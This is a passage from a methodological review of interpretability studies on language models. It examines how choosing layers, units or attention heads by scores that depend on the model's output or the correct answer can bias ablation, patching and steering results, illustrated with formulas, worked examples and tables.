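where $\bar a$ is the average, $s$ the standard deviation and $n$ the number of texts. If a unit averages 0.60 on 100 sentences and 0.50 on 100 strings of non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.20 on both, then $t$ is about 3.5. The researchers ranked the units by this number, kept those at the top and ablated them. According to *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025), the ablation significantly impaired the models on linguistic tasks.

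*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) selected units in the same way for particular rules of English grammar. The outcome was accuracy on BLiMP, a benchmark that tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a similar ungrammatical one. Across seven models, ablating the top 1% of units for a rule reduced accuracy by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for a random 1%.

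To check whether the selection was stable, the study also chose units separately on two halves of the sentences. Two random selections of 1% would share 0.01% of all units. The rules with the most stable units didn't have significantly larger ablation effects, so a more reliable score doesn't necessarily mean that a site matters more.

*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) applied localizers to a more abstract ability in 20 models, looking for units involved in theory of mind, which is reasoning about what other people believe and want. The researchers predicted that ablating these units would also impair pragmatic reasoning (working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words) but not basic linguistic performance. They found that the units generally contributed to pragmatic performance.

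As a control, they ablated the "least active" units. If these units were already close to zero, setting them to zero would change very little, so almost any other set would look important by comparison. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer* uses both random units and units with minimal activation as controls, in 11 language models and five models that also process images.

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) argues that outlier neurons could explain the results of AlKhamissi and colleagues. These few neurons have exceptionally large activations, and setting them to zero may damage the model whatever their role in language. The t-statistic divides by the spread, so large activations alone don't raise a neuron's rank, but an outlier neuron that responds slightly and reliably more to sentences would still rank near the top. Comparing with random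 units wouldn't reveal the problem, because a random 1% would include on average only 0.1 of a model's ten largest outliers.

If this objection is right, the mistake is calling the selected units a language network. The measured effect of ablating them can still be accurate, so the objection is separate from selection bias. A researcher could check it by comparing the units with others of similar activation size, and by testing whether the ablation harms language more than other abilities.

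The localizer is harder to tune than most formulas because neuroscientists were already using its contrast in 2010, long before anyone ablated units in modern language models. Researchers still have to decide what share of units to select and what value to replace them with. If they reported only the share that produced the largest drop, they would be choosing by outcome.

### TopoSteer and the spread of differences between examples

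*TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing a steering layer by how much the activation differences between paired examples vary around their average, which serves as the steering vector. It uses about 700 pairs for each of six behaviours, such as conscientiousness. Both examples in a pair contain the same question, but one ends with the answer that matches the behaviour and the other with the answer that doesn't.

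They first standardise the activations at each layer, so that every coordinate has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For each pair, they then subtract one activation from the other to get a displacement, and treat the displacements as a cloud of points:

$$\delta_i = \tilde a(x_i^+) - \tilde a(x_i^-)$$

The score is the length of the cloud's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of straight links that connects all the points. If three displacements lie at (1, 1), (4, 1) and (4, 5), the distances between them are 3, 4 and 5. The tree uses the two shorter links, so the score is 7.

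Adding the same vector to every displacement doesn't change the score, so the average displacement affects it only indirectly, through the standardisation, because a larger separation between the two groups makes the standardised cloud smaller. Nguyen and colleagues prove that when the examples vary more around fixed group averages, the score rises while the groups become harder to separate. Their score can therefore rank layers differently from a readability score, but the proof doesn't show which ranking is better for steering.

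They tested this by steering at the chosen layers and measuring the probability of the matching answer on 100 other examples per behaviour. The main comparison was with LayerNavigator, an earlier rule that also requires no steering. It adds a measure of how well the groups separate along the steering direction to the average cosine between the individual displacements and that direction. The random baseline drew layers from the middle third of the network. The table gives the average probability of the matching answer, in percent, after steering at one layer. The last column shows a variant that scales every displacement to length 1 before building the tree.

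| Model | No steering | Random | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | Unit-length variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama-8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen-3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen-7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 |

Averaged over the five models, TopoSteer beat a random middle layer by 1.4 percentage points and LayerNavigator by 0.4. The researchers also steered at two and three layers, which gives 15 comparisons with LayerNavigator. They report 10 wins, one tie and four losses, which is the record of the unit-length variant and also of the better of the two versions in each comparison. The score the paper defines as its method has seven wins, one tie and seven losses.

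The variant's largest gains were in Qwen-3B, where it chose the last of the 36 layers for all six behaviours. A change there affects the logits almost directly, and the outcome was the probability of answering "Yes" or "No". Steering towards an emotion in free text failed at such late layers in Qwen2.5-Omni, as described earlier, so these gains may not carry over to longer responses.

Nguyen and colleagues report how well steering works with the rule, but not how often the rule finds the best layer. They could have calculated that rate, because they also tested W2S-Multi, which measures the effect of steering at every layer on 200 validation prompts per behaviour and then trains a small network to choose layers for each new prompt. W2S-Multi averaged 81.3% over all models and numbers of layers, compared with 78.9% for TopoSteer, but took about twice as long to run. Its higher score may come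 partly from choosing layers separately for each prompt.

TopoSteer also doesn't meet the definition of an outcome-blind rule, because it scores activations from text that includes the matching answer. The evaluation examples were separate, so chance variation in them couldn't affect the score.

### Choosing the layers where the differences agree

In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied steering with a single direction. They tried 20 concepts, such as humour, flattery and an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge. For each concept, they used five pairs of contrasting instructions and 100 questions, which gave 500 difference vectors at every layer. They computed the score from activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

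The score for a layer is the average cosine between all pairs of these differences, each scaled to length 1:

$$A(\ell) = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \hat v_i \cdot \hat v_j$$

With $N = 500$, this is an average over 124,750 pairs. If three differences point at 0°, 30° and 60° in a plane, their pairwise cosines are 0.87, 0.87 and 0.50, so the score is 0.74. A high score means the concept changes the activations in a similar direction across questions and wordings of the instruction.

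Robertson and colleagues used the score to narrow a search over layers and steering strengths. An optimisation program tried 50 combinations, using either all layers or only the 15 with the highest alignment. Another language model graded the responses to 100 questions for how strongly they expressed the concept and how coherent they were, and the result was the average of the two grades. In three models, restricting the layers cut the average number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best result from 13.7 to 8.2. The best result changed by only 0.16 points on a 100-point scale.

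The 15 layers included the best layer in 75% of the 60 combinations of model and concept. Fifteen random layers would include it about 33% of the time, because the models have 27, 63 and 81 layers by the paper's count. But random layers are a weak baseline, since the best layers are rarely near either end of the network. The middle 15 layers of each model, which can be chosen without any data, would include the best layer in 41 of the 60 combinations (68%), based on the best settings Robertson and colleagues report finding.

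The list covers several ways of building the steering vector, so the two percentages may not be strictly comparable. The standard error of the 75% is about 5.6 points, so there is little evidence that alignment finds the best layer more often than the middle window does. The window finds the best layer in 32 of 40 cases in the two Gemma models but only 9 of 20 in Llama-3.3-70B, where most of the best layers come before the middle. The restriction also saved the largest share of trials in Llama (42.7%), so alignment may be most useful in large models.

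Alignment narrows the choice, but the optimiser still picks the final layer and strength by their results, so the choice still depends on the outcome. The optimiser also searched and measured its best result on the same 100 questions, so picking the best of 50 trials could inflate that result by up to about 2.25 standard errors (the winner's curse).

### Formulas adjusted after the results

The two geometric rules almost contradict each other. The unit-length variant of TopoSteer gives high scores to layers where the examples' displacements differ in direction, whereas Robertson and colleagues look for layers where they agree. The squared distance between the endpoints of two unit vectors at an angle $\theta$ is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, so the tree that connects the displacements gets longer, and the TopoSteer score higher, as their directions diverge.

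Both rules might work in their own settings, because the studies differ in where they take the activations, how they scale them and what they count as success. But a researcher evidently can't determine from geometry alone whether to prefer high or low scores. If she decides by checking which choice steers better, her selection rule depends on the outcome.

Nguyen and colleagues show how much results can improve when the score is chosen after the fact. In an appendix, they compare many geometric scores on the test examples, using up to seven distance measures and four numbers of layers. The best combination for each of 30 pairs of model and behaviour matches or beats LayerNavigator in 29, by 4.0 points on average. They call this an upper bound chosen after the fact, and no single score was best throughout. The recommended score, or one that must rank the layers identically, is listed as the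 best in only six of the 30 pairs.

Some of the 4.0 points could come from the winner's curse, since the researchers picked and measured each combination on the same test examples.

Robertson and colleagues also used steering results to choose their formula. They prefer activations from the end of the prompt because they report that the same score, calculated on the model's responses, fails to find the most effective layers in the vast majority of cases. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to luck.

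Restricting the search to 15 layers clearly hurt steering in 8 of the 60 combinations. In Gemma 2 2B, for instance, alignment for the Golden Gate concept peaked in early layers, while steering worked best at layers 24 and 25, which weren't among the 15. The researchers noticed that such failures mostly occurred when the two versions of the score disagreed across layers. They later changed the method to search the top 15 layers from both versions, usually 20 to 25 in total, when the correlation between the versions was below 0.2. This raised the share of best layers found from 75% to 83% and halved the number of failures to four. The evidence for this change is weaker, because they measured the improvement on the same 60 combinations and a longer list of layers would also contain the best one more often by chance.

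Such adjustments don't bias the effect measured at a site if the researcher then freezes the formula and uses new prompts. But the formula's success rate on the models and behaviours used to develop it will tend to overstate how well it works on others. A fair test of the alignment rule would apply it unchanged, with its 15 layers and its cut-off of 0.2, to new models and concepts, and compare it with choosing the middle 15 layers.

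## Activations that already contain the answer

As noted earlier, a score computed from activations near the end of a network can depend on the outcome, because those activations largely determine the output. The logits are just the final activation $h_{\text{final}}$, rescaled and multiplied by a fixed matrix, so the difference between two of them is

$$\text{logit}_{\text{Paris}} - \text{logit}_{\text{Rome}} = (w_{\text{Paris}} - w_{\text{Rome}}) \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_{\text{final}})$$

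where $w_{\text{Paris}}$ and $w_{\text{Rome}}$ are the rows of the matrix for the two words. The matrix is part of the model, so a researcher who has the final activation can calculate the answer from it.

If $w_{\text{Paris}} - w_{\text{Rome}}$ has length 2, moving the rescaled activation 5 units in that direction raises the Paris logit by 10 relative to the Rome logit, which is the whole gap between the clean and corrupted runs in the Eiffel Tower example. The same kind of edit works for any two words, so we learn nothing from it about how the model finds a landmark's city.

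### Patching one block before the end

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) patched the last two blocks of Mamba-130M, a small language model. Its 24 blocks correspond to a transformer's layers, but they pass information between positions through a running memory instead of attention. Jiang fine-tuned the model on two tasks. In the parity task, the model receives a sequence of zeros and ones and outputs, at each position, whether the number of ones so far is odd. In the bracket task, it outputs how many brackets are still open.

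For each task, Jiang fine-tuned four copies and tested each on 200 pairs of sequences whose correct answers differed at a middle position. Copying the activation at that position from one sequence into the other after the last block gave 100% recovery. This was guaranteed, because only the rescaling and the output matrix come after that block, and both treat each position separately. Copying one block earlier gave 97.5% recovery for parity and 98.4% for brackets.

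The result one block earlier is informative because the last block could still have drawn on the other sequence's earlier positions. It shows that the answer was practically settled by then, but not where the model computed it.

A readability rule can easily lead to these blocks. Jiang picks the earliest layer whose probe accuracy is within half a percentage point of the best, and for parity this was always one of the last two blocks. A researcher who chose her site this way would report a recovery of about 97.5% or 100%. Her estimate would have no selection bias, but she would learn little except that late activations determine the output.

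### Excluding the layers that encode the answer

*Have I Seen Enough?*, the study of video models described earlier, tried to avoid such layers by excluding those where the model's own answer was easy to read. In a live video, a question may arrive before the event that answers it. The paper uses "readiness" to mean whether the evidence has appeared.

The labels came from timestamps that mark the evidence for each question. In the standard format, a model sees 32 frames from a 16-second window. A window counts as ready if it covers all the evidence and as not ready if it covers none. The researchers excluded from probe training any window that covers only part of the evidence. They could label every window without looking at the model's answer.

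One study trained probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt. Their AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.90 across seven models on one set of videos. To rule out that the probes were only detecting something eye-catching in the picture, the researchers also paired each of two questions about a video with each of two windows, where each window contained the evidence for only one of the questions. In this design, any score that ignores the question has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The probe reached 0.73, and for 66% of the windows it gave the higher score to the question whose evidence was in the window.

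For the intervention, they trained the probe on one set of videos, selected the site on a validation set and then kept that site fixed. In late layers, the AUROC for predicting the letter of the model's own answer was above 0.99 across four sources of footage and five models. In every layer where the AUROC for readiness exceeded about 0.72, the AUROC for the letter was between 0.90 and 1.00, and the rule excluded all of these layers.

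The table shows how the rule works, with invented scores at the five depths where they took activations.

| Depth | Readiness | Answer letter | Eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.62 | yes |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 | yes |
| 65% | 0.78 | 0.94 | no |
| 80% | 0.83 | 0.99 | no |
| 90% | 0.82 | 1.00 | no |

Readiness is easiest to read from the layer at 80% of the network's depth. The exclusion rule instead selects the layer at 50%, where readiness is harder to read but the model's answer isn't yet obvious.

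### Do the thresholds of 0.72 and 0.80 fit together?

The frozen probe also had to reach an AUROC of 0.80 on a reworded prompt, which let the model reply that there wasn't enough evidence yet. This requirement seems to conflict with the exclusion rule, since an eligible layer has a readiness score of at most about 0.72.

The two figures are compatible if the probe does better on the reworded prompt, where readiness may be easier to detect because the model has to decide whether to answer. They are also compatible if they come from different footage, since the study's main results range from 0.72 to 0.99 depending on the videos and the format. But the paper presents 0.72 as a general pattern, and its appendix on the interventions describes the site only as mid-depth, without giving its layer or either score there. Readers therefore can't check by what margin the site met both requirements.

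If readiness really is easier to read with the reworded prompt, the activations may already encode the choice to hold back, which was the outcome of the intervention. The appendix reports a check on the answer letter, but not whether one of the letters stood for holding back. A more direct check would measure how well the choice between answering and holding back can be read at the site.

### What the intervention did

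The researchers used pairs of windows from cooking videos, one with a particular action and one without, and asked a model which action the person performs. From the training pairs, they calculated the difference between the two windows' activations and found the 32 directions along which these differences vary most. Then, for windows without the action, they replaced the activation's values along those directions with the values from the partner window. The partner also determined the size of the edit, leaving nothing to tune. As a control, they used values from another pair's partner and matched the size of the edit.

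In Qwen3-VL-8B, the edit switched the model from holding back to answering in 101 cases, compared with 3 for the control. It also raised the log-odds of answering by 0.39 more than the control did (95% interval 0.33 to 0.45). If the model would otherwise have answered 50% of the time, it would now answer about 60% of the time. The effect was larger than that of any of the 35 other directions the researchers tried.

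Running the same procedure on InternVL3.5-8B without choosing a new site produced 91 switches against 7. Both models contain the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 language model and differ in how they process images, so this replication provides little evidence about other language models.

The partner window shows the action, so its activation might also contain the right answer, and the edit could have copied that answer across. Two results count against this. First, the mix of answers the model favoured stayed within a margin the researchers had set beforehand. Second, the effect at the mid-depth site became stronger when they randomised the order of the options. When the right answer always has the same letter, the readiness direction in late layers nearly coincides with the direction that produces that letter, and randomising the order removed this link.

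The researchers claim only that adding the readiness signal is enough to change whether the model answers. When they subtracted it, the effect was no more specific than the control's, so they found no evidence that the model needs the signal. They also acknowledge that they tested one main site, one kind of matched pair and two models.

### The ordinary answer and the effect of an edit

The exclusion rule uses the model's ordinary answer, but this doesn't cause the winner's curse, because that answer is the same whichever layer the researcher later edits. Chance variation in it therefore can't favour one layer's effect over another's. The researchers also measured the effects on videos they hadn't used to choose the site.

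The rule probably makes the measured effect smaller, since it removes the layers where an edit would change the answer most directly. Its main consequence is that an effect at an eligible layer is better evidence that the model uses the variable, because the edit can change the answer only through later computation.

The choice of layer can still depend on the outcome if researchers adjust the cut-off after seeing the effects. The appendix gives no exact cut-off for the letter's AUROC. In the invented table, any cut-off between 0.76 and 0.94 leads to the same layer, but a cut-off of 0.70 would lead to the layer at 40% of the depth. A researcher could report this range to show how much her choice depends on the cut-off.

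Dropping a late layer is safer than keeping it and trying to delete the direction from which the answer can be read. Jiang tested this kind of deletion in small models trained from scratch, where the variable under study was also the model's answer. On the parity task, a probe recovered the answer with an accuracy of 0.987 before the deletion, and a new probe trained on the edited activations reached 0.988. On the bracket task, new probes were still right 31–45% of the time after Jiang had removed 100 of the 128 dimensions, compared with about 9% for guessing. Even removing 100 random dimensions eliminated 31–64% of the models' accuracy above chance.

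The check and the edit also have to apply to the same activation, and it is easy to mismatch them near the end of a network. In the software for the Pythia models, the last saved activation is taken after the final rescaling, but the usual edit acts before it. *Have I Seen Enough?* reports a similar problem, where two ways of editing what was meant to be the same layer took effect one layer apart. If the answer becomes readable abruptly, an error of one layer can turn an eligible site into an ineligible one.

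### Reading output words from middle layers

The logit lens is a popular way to look inside a language model. The researcher takes the activation after layer $\ell$ and applies the final rescaling and output matrix to it, as though the remaining layers didn't exist:

$$\text{lens}_\ell = W\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$$

This ranks every word in the vocabulary at each layer. For the Eiffel Tower prompt, "Paris" might rank 4,000th after layer 10 and first after layer 24.

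A researcher who chooses the earliest layer where "Paris" ranks first is using the target continuation, and one who looks for the word the model ends up producing is using its output. Both calculate the score from a middle layer without intervening, so it's easy to overlook that they also needed to know the answer.

The lens can even predict the effect of a patch. Suppose she copies the activation at the last token from the clean run into the corrupted run, and later layers pass the change on without reacting to it. Ignoring the rescaling, the logit difference then changes by

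$$(w_{\text{Paris}} - w_{\text{Rome}}) \cdot (h_\ell^{\text{clean}} - h_\ell^{\text{corrupted}})$$

This is also the difference between the two prompts' lens readings. If she ranks layers by this difference, she ranks them by a forecast of the effect. The forecast is exact after the last layer and usually less accurate at earlier layers, where more computation remains.

The lens is more useful for excluding layers. If "Paris" already ranks first, the layer encodes the answer. But a low rank doesn't show that the answer is absent, because the lens only detects it in the form that the output matrix uses. Earlier layers may hold the answer in another form that later layers convert. A probe trained to read the model's answer, like the one in the video study, can detect both forms.

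### Labels that come from the model's answers

A probe also uses the output when its labels come from the output. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained a probe on Qwen3-8B's activations while it reasoned about multiple-choice questions, using the letter the model eventually chose as the label. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe picked the model's letter 79.8% of the time and the right letter 11.5% of the time. The probe had learned to predict the output, so choosing the layer where it scores best would mean choosing the layer where the output is most predictable.

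Using the right answer instead of the model's answer as the label doesn't always help, because the two labels almost always match if the model is nearly always right. Mamba-130M got 99.4% of Jiang's parity cases right, so the labels would have differed in fewer than 1% of cases. Some researchers also keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly, which makes the labels identical. The probe should therefore also be scored on prompts the model gets wrong, where the labels differ.

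The readiness probe passed a test of this kind. On 4,800 windows from cooking videos, it identified ready windows with an AUROC of 0.72 where the model answered wrongly and 0.75 where it answered correctly. But its score also separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.74 among ready windows and 0.73 among windows that weren't ready. The activations reflected whether the model was about to answer correctly, even though the labels came from timestamps and didn't use the model's answers.

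A correctness label depends on both the model's answer and the target continuation. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to tell correct responses from incorrect ones, picks the layer where it does best, and steers there to raise accuracy. If she picks the layer on one set of prompts and measures the effect of steering on another, her estimate of the effect has no winner's curse. But she can't say she chose the layer without using accuracy, because she picked it for how well its activations predict correctness.

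### Gradients computed backwards from the output

Attribution patching, like the edge attribution patching mentioned earlier, estimates the effects of patches from the gradient of the outcome $m$. The researcher runs the model once on each prompt and calculates the gradient backwards from $m$ in the corrupted run. The estimated effect at a site is

$$\text{effect} \approx (h^{\text{clean}} - h^{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial h}$$

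If a site has three numbers that differ by 2, −1 and 0.5 between the prompts, and the gradient is 0.3, −0.2 and 0.4, multiplying each difference by its gradient and adding the results gives an estimate of $0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.0$. One backward pass gives this estimate for every site in the network.

The calculation starts from the outcome, which in the landmark example is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". The resulting number for each site therefore depends on the outcome, though it can look like an internal property of the network. After the last layer, if we ignore the rescaling, the gradient is $w_{\text{Paris}} - w_{\text{Rome}}$, and the estimate equals both the true effect and the difference in lens readings.

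If the researcher uses the same prompts for the gradients and the patches, their errors are closely correlated wherever the approximation is good. The $r$ in the earlier formula for partial leaks is then close to 1, and the measured effect at the chosen site is inflated by nearly the full winner's curse. Using separate prompts removes this bias, as it does for an ordinary sweep.

A gradient calculated backward from a probe's score doesn't use the model's output, unless the probe's labels were based on that output. Han and colleagues used a gradient of this kind to steer Qwen3.5-4B towards a chosen answer. As a check, they first tried to change the answer at the point where the model was about to write it, and this failed in all 400 cases. They concluded that they couldn't interpret the steering results either way.

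### The final answer and the next word

When a model reasons step by step, a probe meant to detect its final answer can detect its next word instead. Suppose a model is comparing three suspects and is about to write that Anna has an alibi. The activation just before "Anna" must contain the information needed to write that name, even if the model will eventually accuse Ben.

Han and colleagues used synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers to separate information about the final answer from information about the next candidate to be mentioned. They selected responses in which Qwen3.5-4B mentioned a wrong candidate before the right one and finally answered correctly. They trained two probes of the same design on the activation just before the first wrong candidate. One predicted the candidate about to appear and was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for guessing. The other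 predicted the final answer and was right only 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first probe was right 86.7% of the time and the second 24.0%.

The final answer became readable only shortly before the model wrote it in its conclusion. The probe's accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before the answer, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before. A researcher who chose the position where the answer is easiest to read would therefore end up right before the answer, where an edit practically changes the word itself. Excluding late layers wouldn't fully solve this, because the next candidate was already readable with 91% accuracy at layer 20 of 32.

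The low accuracy for the final answer doesn't show that the information was missing. When Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the right answer to the activations, the probe reached 97.5% accuracy at full strength but only 24.9% at a thirtieth of that strength. The probe could therefore have missed a natural signal that was weak or in a different form.

Han and colleagues also swapped activations at layer 20, replacing the activation before one candidate with the activation before a different candidate in the same response. The model then named the other candidate in 70.0% of 397 cases, compared with 8.6% when the inserted activation came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any swap. Whether the edit counts as effective therefore depends on whether the chosen outcome is the next word or the final answer. Han and colleagues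 treat the experiment as exploratory and note that the next-word result is close to what one should expect, since the activation must contain what the later layers need to write that word.

The opposite pattern appeared in Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions. At layer 22, the probe for the final answer was 63 percentage points more accurate than a simple baseline, while the probe for the next option mentioned was 23 points more accurate. The final-answer probe was well above the baseline even before the model had mentioned any option. The model, task, positions and type of probe all differed from the first experiment, so it's unclear which of them reversed the result. An attempt to separate the effect of the model from that of the task failed because some of the probes for the next candidate didn't train properly.

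A researcher who wants to intervene in the middle of such reasoning should therefore check how readable the next word and the final answer are at each position. If the outcome is the next word, she can exclude sites where that word is readable, as in the video study. The same rule may be too strict for the final answer. In Qwen3-8B, it could exclude most of the reasoning, even though the effect of an edit made hundreds of words before the answer still has to last through everything the model writes afterwards.

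## Leaks through the continuation, the choice of prompts and the settings

An activation can predict the answer without any access to it. In most language models, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, so the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ is a function of the text up to that point:

$$h_{\ell,t} = f_\ell(x_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

If a researcher runs the model on a prompt alone, the activations she saves cannot depend on the text that comes next. The last activation for "The Eiffel Tower is in" may encode a prediction of "Paris", but it would be the same if her answer key listed "France".

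She loses this protection if she runs "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" through the model before scoring the heads. The activations up to "in" stay the same, but "Paris" adds a position whose activations depend on that word. A score that uses the last position, or averages over all positions, will favour heads that respond to the right answer.

The choice of position can also leak the answer. Suppose the model writes "The tower stands in the French capital, so the city is Paris", and the researcher saves the activation just before "Paris". This activation depends only on earlier words, but she found its position by searching the finished response for the answer. Her rule selects the point where the next word is practically certain and excludes every response that never mentions Paris. She could avoid both problems by using the last token of the prompt or the tenth token of every response.

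Some rules use the response to find a position but ignore the answer it contains. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) patches "filler" tokens, which for one of its models are mostly line breaks and indentation in the response. This rule uses the model's output, so it isn't outcome-blind. But the leak matters only if the layout is related to the answer, for example if the model writes more lists when it is wrong.

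### Retrieval heads

Retrieval heads are a harder case, because their score looks like a plain measurement of attention. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a short sentence, the needle, in a long unrelated text and asked a question that only the needle answers. One needle recommends a sandwich in Dolores Park, in sunny weather, as the best way to enjoy San Francisco. A head gets credit for a token if the model writes that token, the token belongs to the needle, and the head's highest attention at that step is on the same token in the needle. With $g_h$ for the tokens credited to head $h$ and $k$ for the tokens in the needle, the score is

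$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h|}{|k|}$$

The score therefore counts a token the head attends to only if the model then outputs it. If a head attends to the right token at each of ten steps but the model outputs only six of the ten tokens, the head scores 0.6. If the model answers that you should go to the beach instead, every head scores zero. Because the needle is also the right answer, the score uses both the output and the target continuation, but not the effect of any intervention.

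This doesn't cause a winner's curse in the main result. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 runs and report masking the heads on a different set of needle tests. According to the version published in 2025, accuracy was 63.6% after masking the top 20 heads in a long-context version of Llama 2 7B, and 94.7% after masking 20 random heads.

They also report that retrieval heads are only partly active, or inactive, when the model fails to find the needle. This is partly true by definition, because a head can't score on a token the model didn't write, so a failed answer guarantees low scores whatever the head attends to. Their observation that the heads mostly attended to the start of the input when the model invented an answer is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on the score.

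Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, used the same token to choose the heads and to test them. At each step, they let the model produce a token, discarded it, and found the heads that attended to that token in the needle more than to any other token. They then masked these heads and had the model repeat the step. In Llama 3.1 8B, this harmed retrieval far more than masking a fixed set of retrieval heads or random heads, with the number of heads matched on average.

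The result is a fair estimate of what happens when someone masks whichever heads are copying the current token. But the comparison with the fixed heads is uneven, because only the step-by-step choice used the token under test. A fairer test would choose the heads before the token exists. This may be possible, because Lin and colleagues report a correlation of 0.931 between the model's final activation at one step and the pattern of retrieval scores at the next. But their method searches for the combinations of these numbers that correlate best, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

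*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) openly uses the correct answer to score heads. A head's score is its contribution to the correct answer's logit from attending to the needle, minus its contribution from attending to an equal length of other text. The score includes only steps where the model produces a correct answer token. On 800 held-out trials with Qwen3-8B, ablating the top 50 heads by this score reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to 0.000. Ablating the top 50 by the copying score reduced it to 0.292.

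One might object that removing heads that write the answer must lower its logit, whether or not they retrieve anything. In response, Gema and colleagues ablated the heads with the most negative scores, which had little effect. They describe these heads as contributing strongly to the answer, but from text outside the needle. However, a head can also get a negative score by lowering the answer's logit when it reads the needle, and removing it would raise that logit. A stricter control would ablate only heads that raise the answer's logit from text outside the needle. Their finding that arithmetic and the recall of well-known facts survived the original ablation is more convincing, since it shows that the ablated heads aren't needed for every kind of answer.

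A score can also find such heads without using the answer. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, add up the attention from the words of the question to the relevant document:

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{i \in q}\ \sum_{j \in D^*} A_h(i \to j)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $D^*$ the relevant document, and $A_h(i \to j)$ the head's attention from token $i$ to token $j$. The calculation requires a label for the relevant document, but not the text of the answer or the model's response. With 70 examples from another task, this score selected 32 heads in Llama 3.1 8B, and masking them made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Masking the top 32 heads by the copying score did much less harm, and only eight heads were on both lists. Zhang and colleagues changed both the score and the data, so the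 improvement isn't due to the score alone. Still, their result shows that a researcher can find heads with a large effect on retrieval without using the model's output.

### Keeping only the prompts that the model gets right

Before intervening, many researchers drop the prompts that the model answers wrongly. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) does this so that a changed answer counts as a real change and not as noise in an answer that was already wrong. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) does it so that the clean run is a valid comparison. Both aims are reasonable, but the filter changes which prompts the result describes and can change the size of the effect.

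Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 prompts right, and a researcher ablates two heads in turn.

| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that become wrong | 120 | 120 |
| Wrong answers that become right | 0 | 120 |
| Drop in accuracy on all 1,000 prompts | 12 points | 0 points |
| Drop in accuracy on the 600 kept prompts | 20 points | 20 points |

On the kept prompts, the two heads look equally important. But removing head B only changes which questions the model gets right, and its accuracy on the full set stays at 60%. After filtering, accuracy starts at 100% and can only fall, so any edit that changes which questions the model gets right looks harmful. Using more prompts doesn't help, because the error comes from the filtering rather than estimation noise. If the model's answers are sampled at random, accuracy on the kept prompts will fall in a second run even without any ablation.

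The filter also tends to keep the prompts on which a site matters most. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same 2,000 problems in digits and in words. The median accuracy was 87.4% for digits, 36.4% for English words and 6.8% for Italian. In each model, they found the 1% of units that contributed most to its answers on the digit problems. They then estimated how much these units contributed to each answer on the word problems. In 12 of the 13 models, the contribution was significantly larger on the English problems the model got right, with a median correlation of 0.38.

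If a model had this correlation and the median accuracy in English, keeping only its correct answers would raise the average contribution by about half a standard deviation. In Italian, doing so would leave the typical model with only about 136 of the 2,000 problems. De Varda and colleagues measured contributions to the model's own answer rather than to the correct one so that they could include the problems models get wrong.

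Filtering does little harm when the model is nearly always right. The parity study kept 90–98% of its pairs on two tasks but only 57–77% on a third, where the model had to produce a larger number. Suppose an ablation reduced accuracy by 20 points on the kept prompts. If 98% of prompts were kept, accuracy on all prompts would drop by 17.6 to 19.6 points, depending on how many wrong answers the ablation corrected. If 57% were kept, the overall change could be anything from a drop of 11.4 points to a gain of 31.6.

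The filter is also harmless if the researcher only wants to know how the model produces its correct answers, and says so. A matched control on the same prompts helps too, because it will show a similar drop if it reshuffles answers as much as the intervention does. Like the rule that excludes answer-encoding layers, the filter can't favor one site over another by chance.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies instructions not to use a certain word. It patches 250 prompts, half of them failures and half successes where available, and reports the two groups separately. A reader who wants the overall effect has to weight the groups by how often the model fails in practice.

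A filter causes selection bias in the strict sense when prompts used to choose the site also appear in the final test. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studies prompts on which a misleading cue changed the model's answer. It reports that in Llama, two of the ten test prompts for each combination of cue and dataset were also used to select the heads. If the overlap was random, about a fifth of the winner's curse in the selection data carries over to the test. The study did, however, fix the range of layers to search before ranking any heads.

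### Settings tuned after a blind choice

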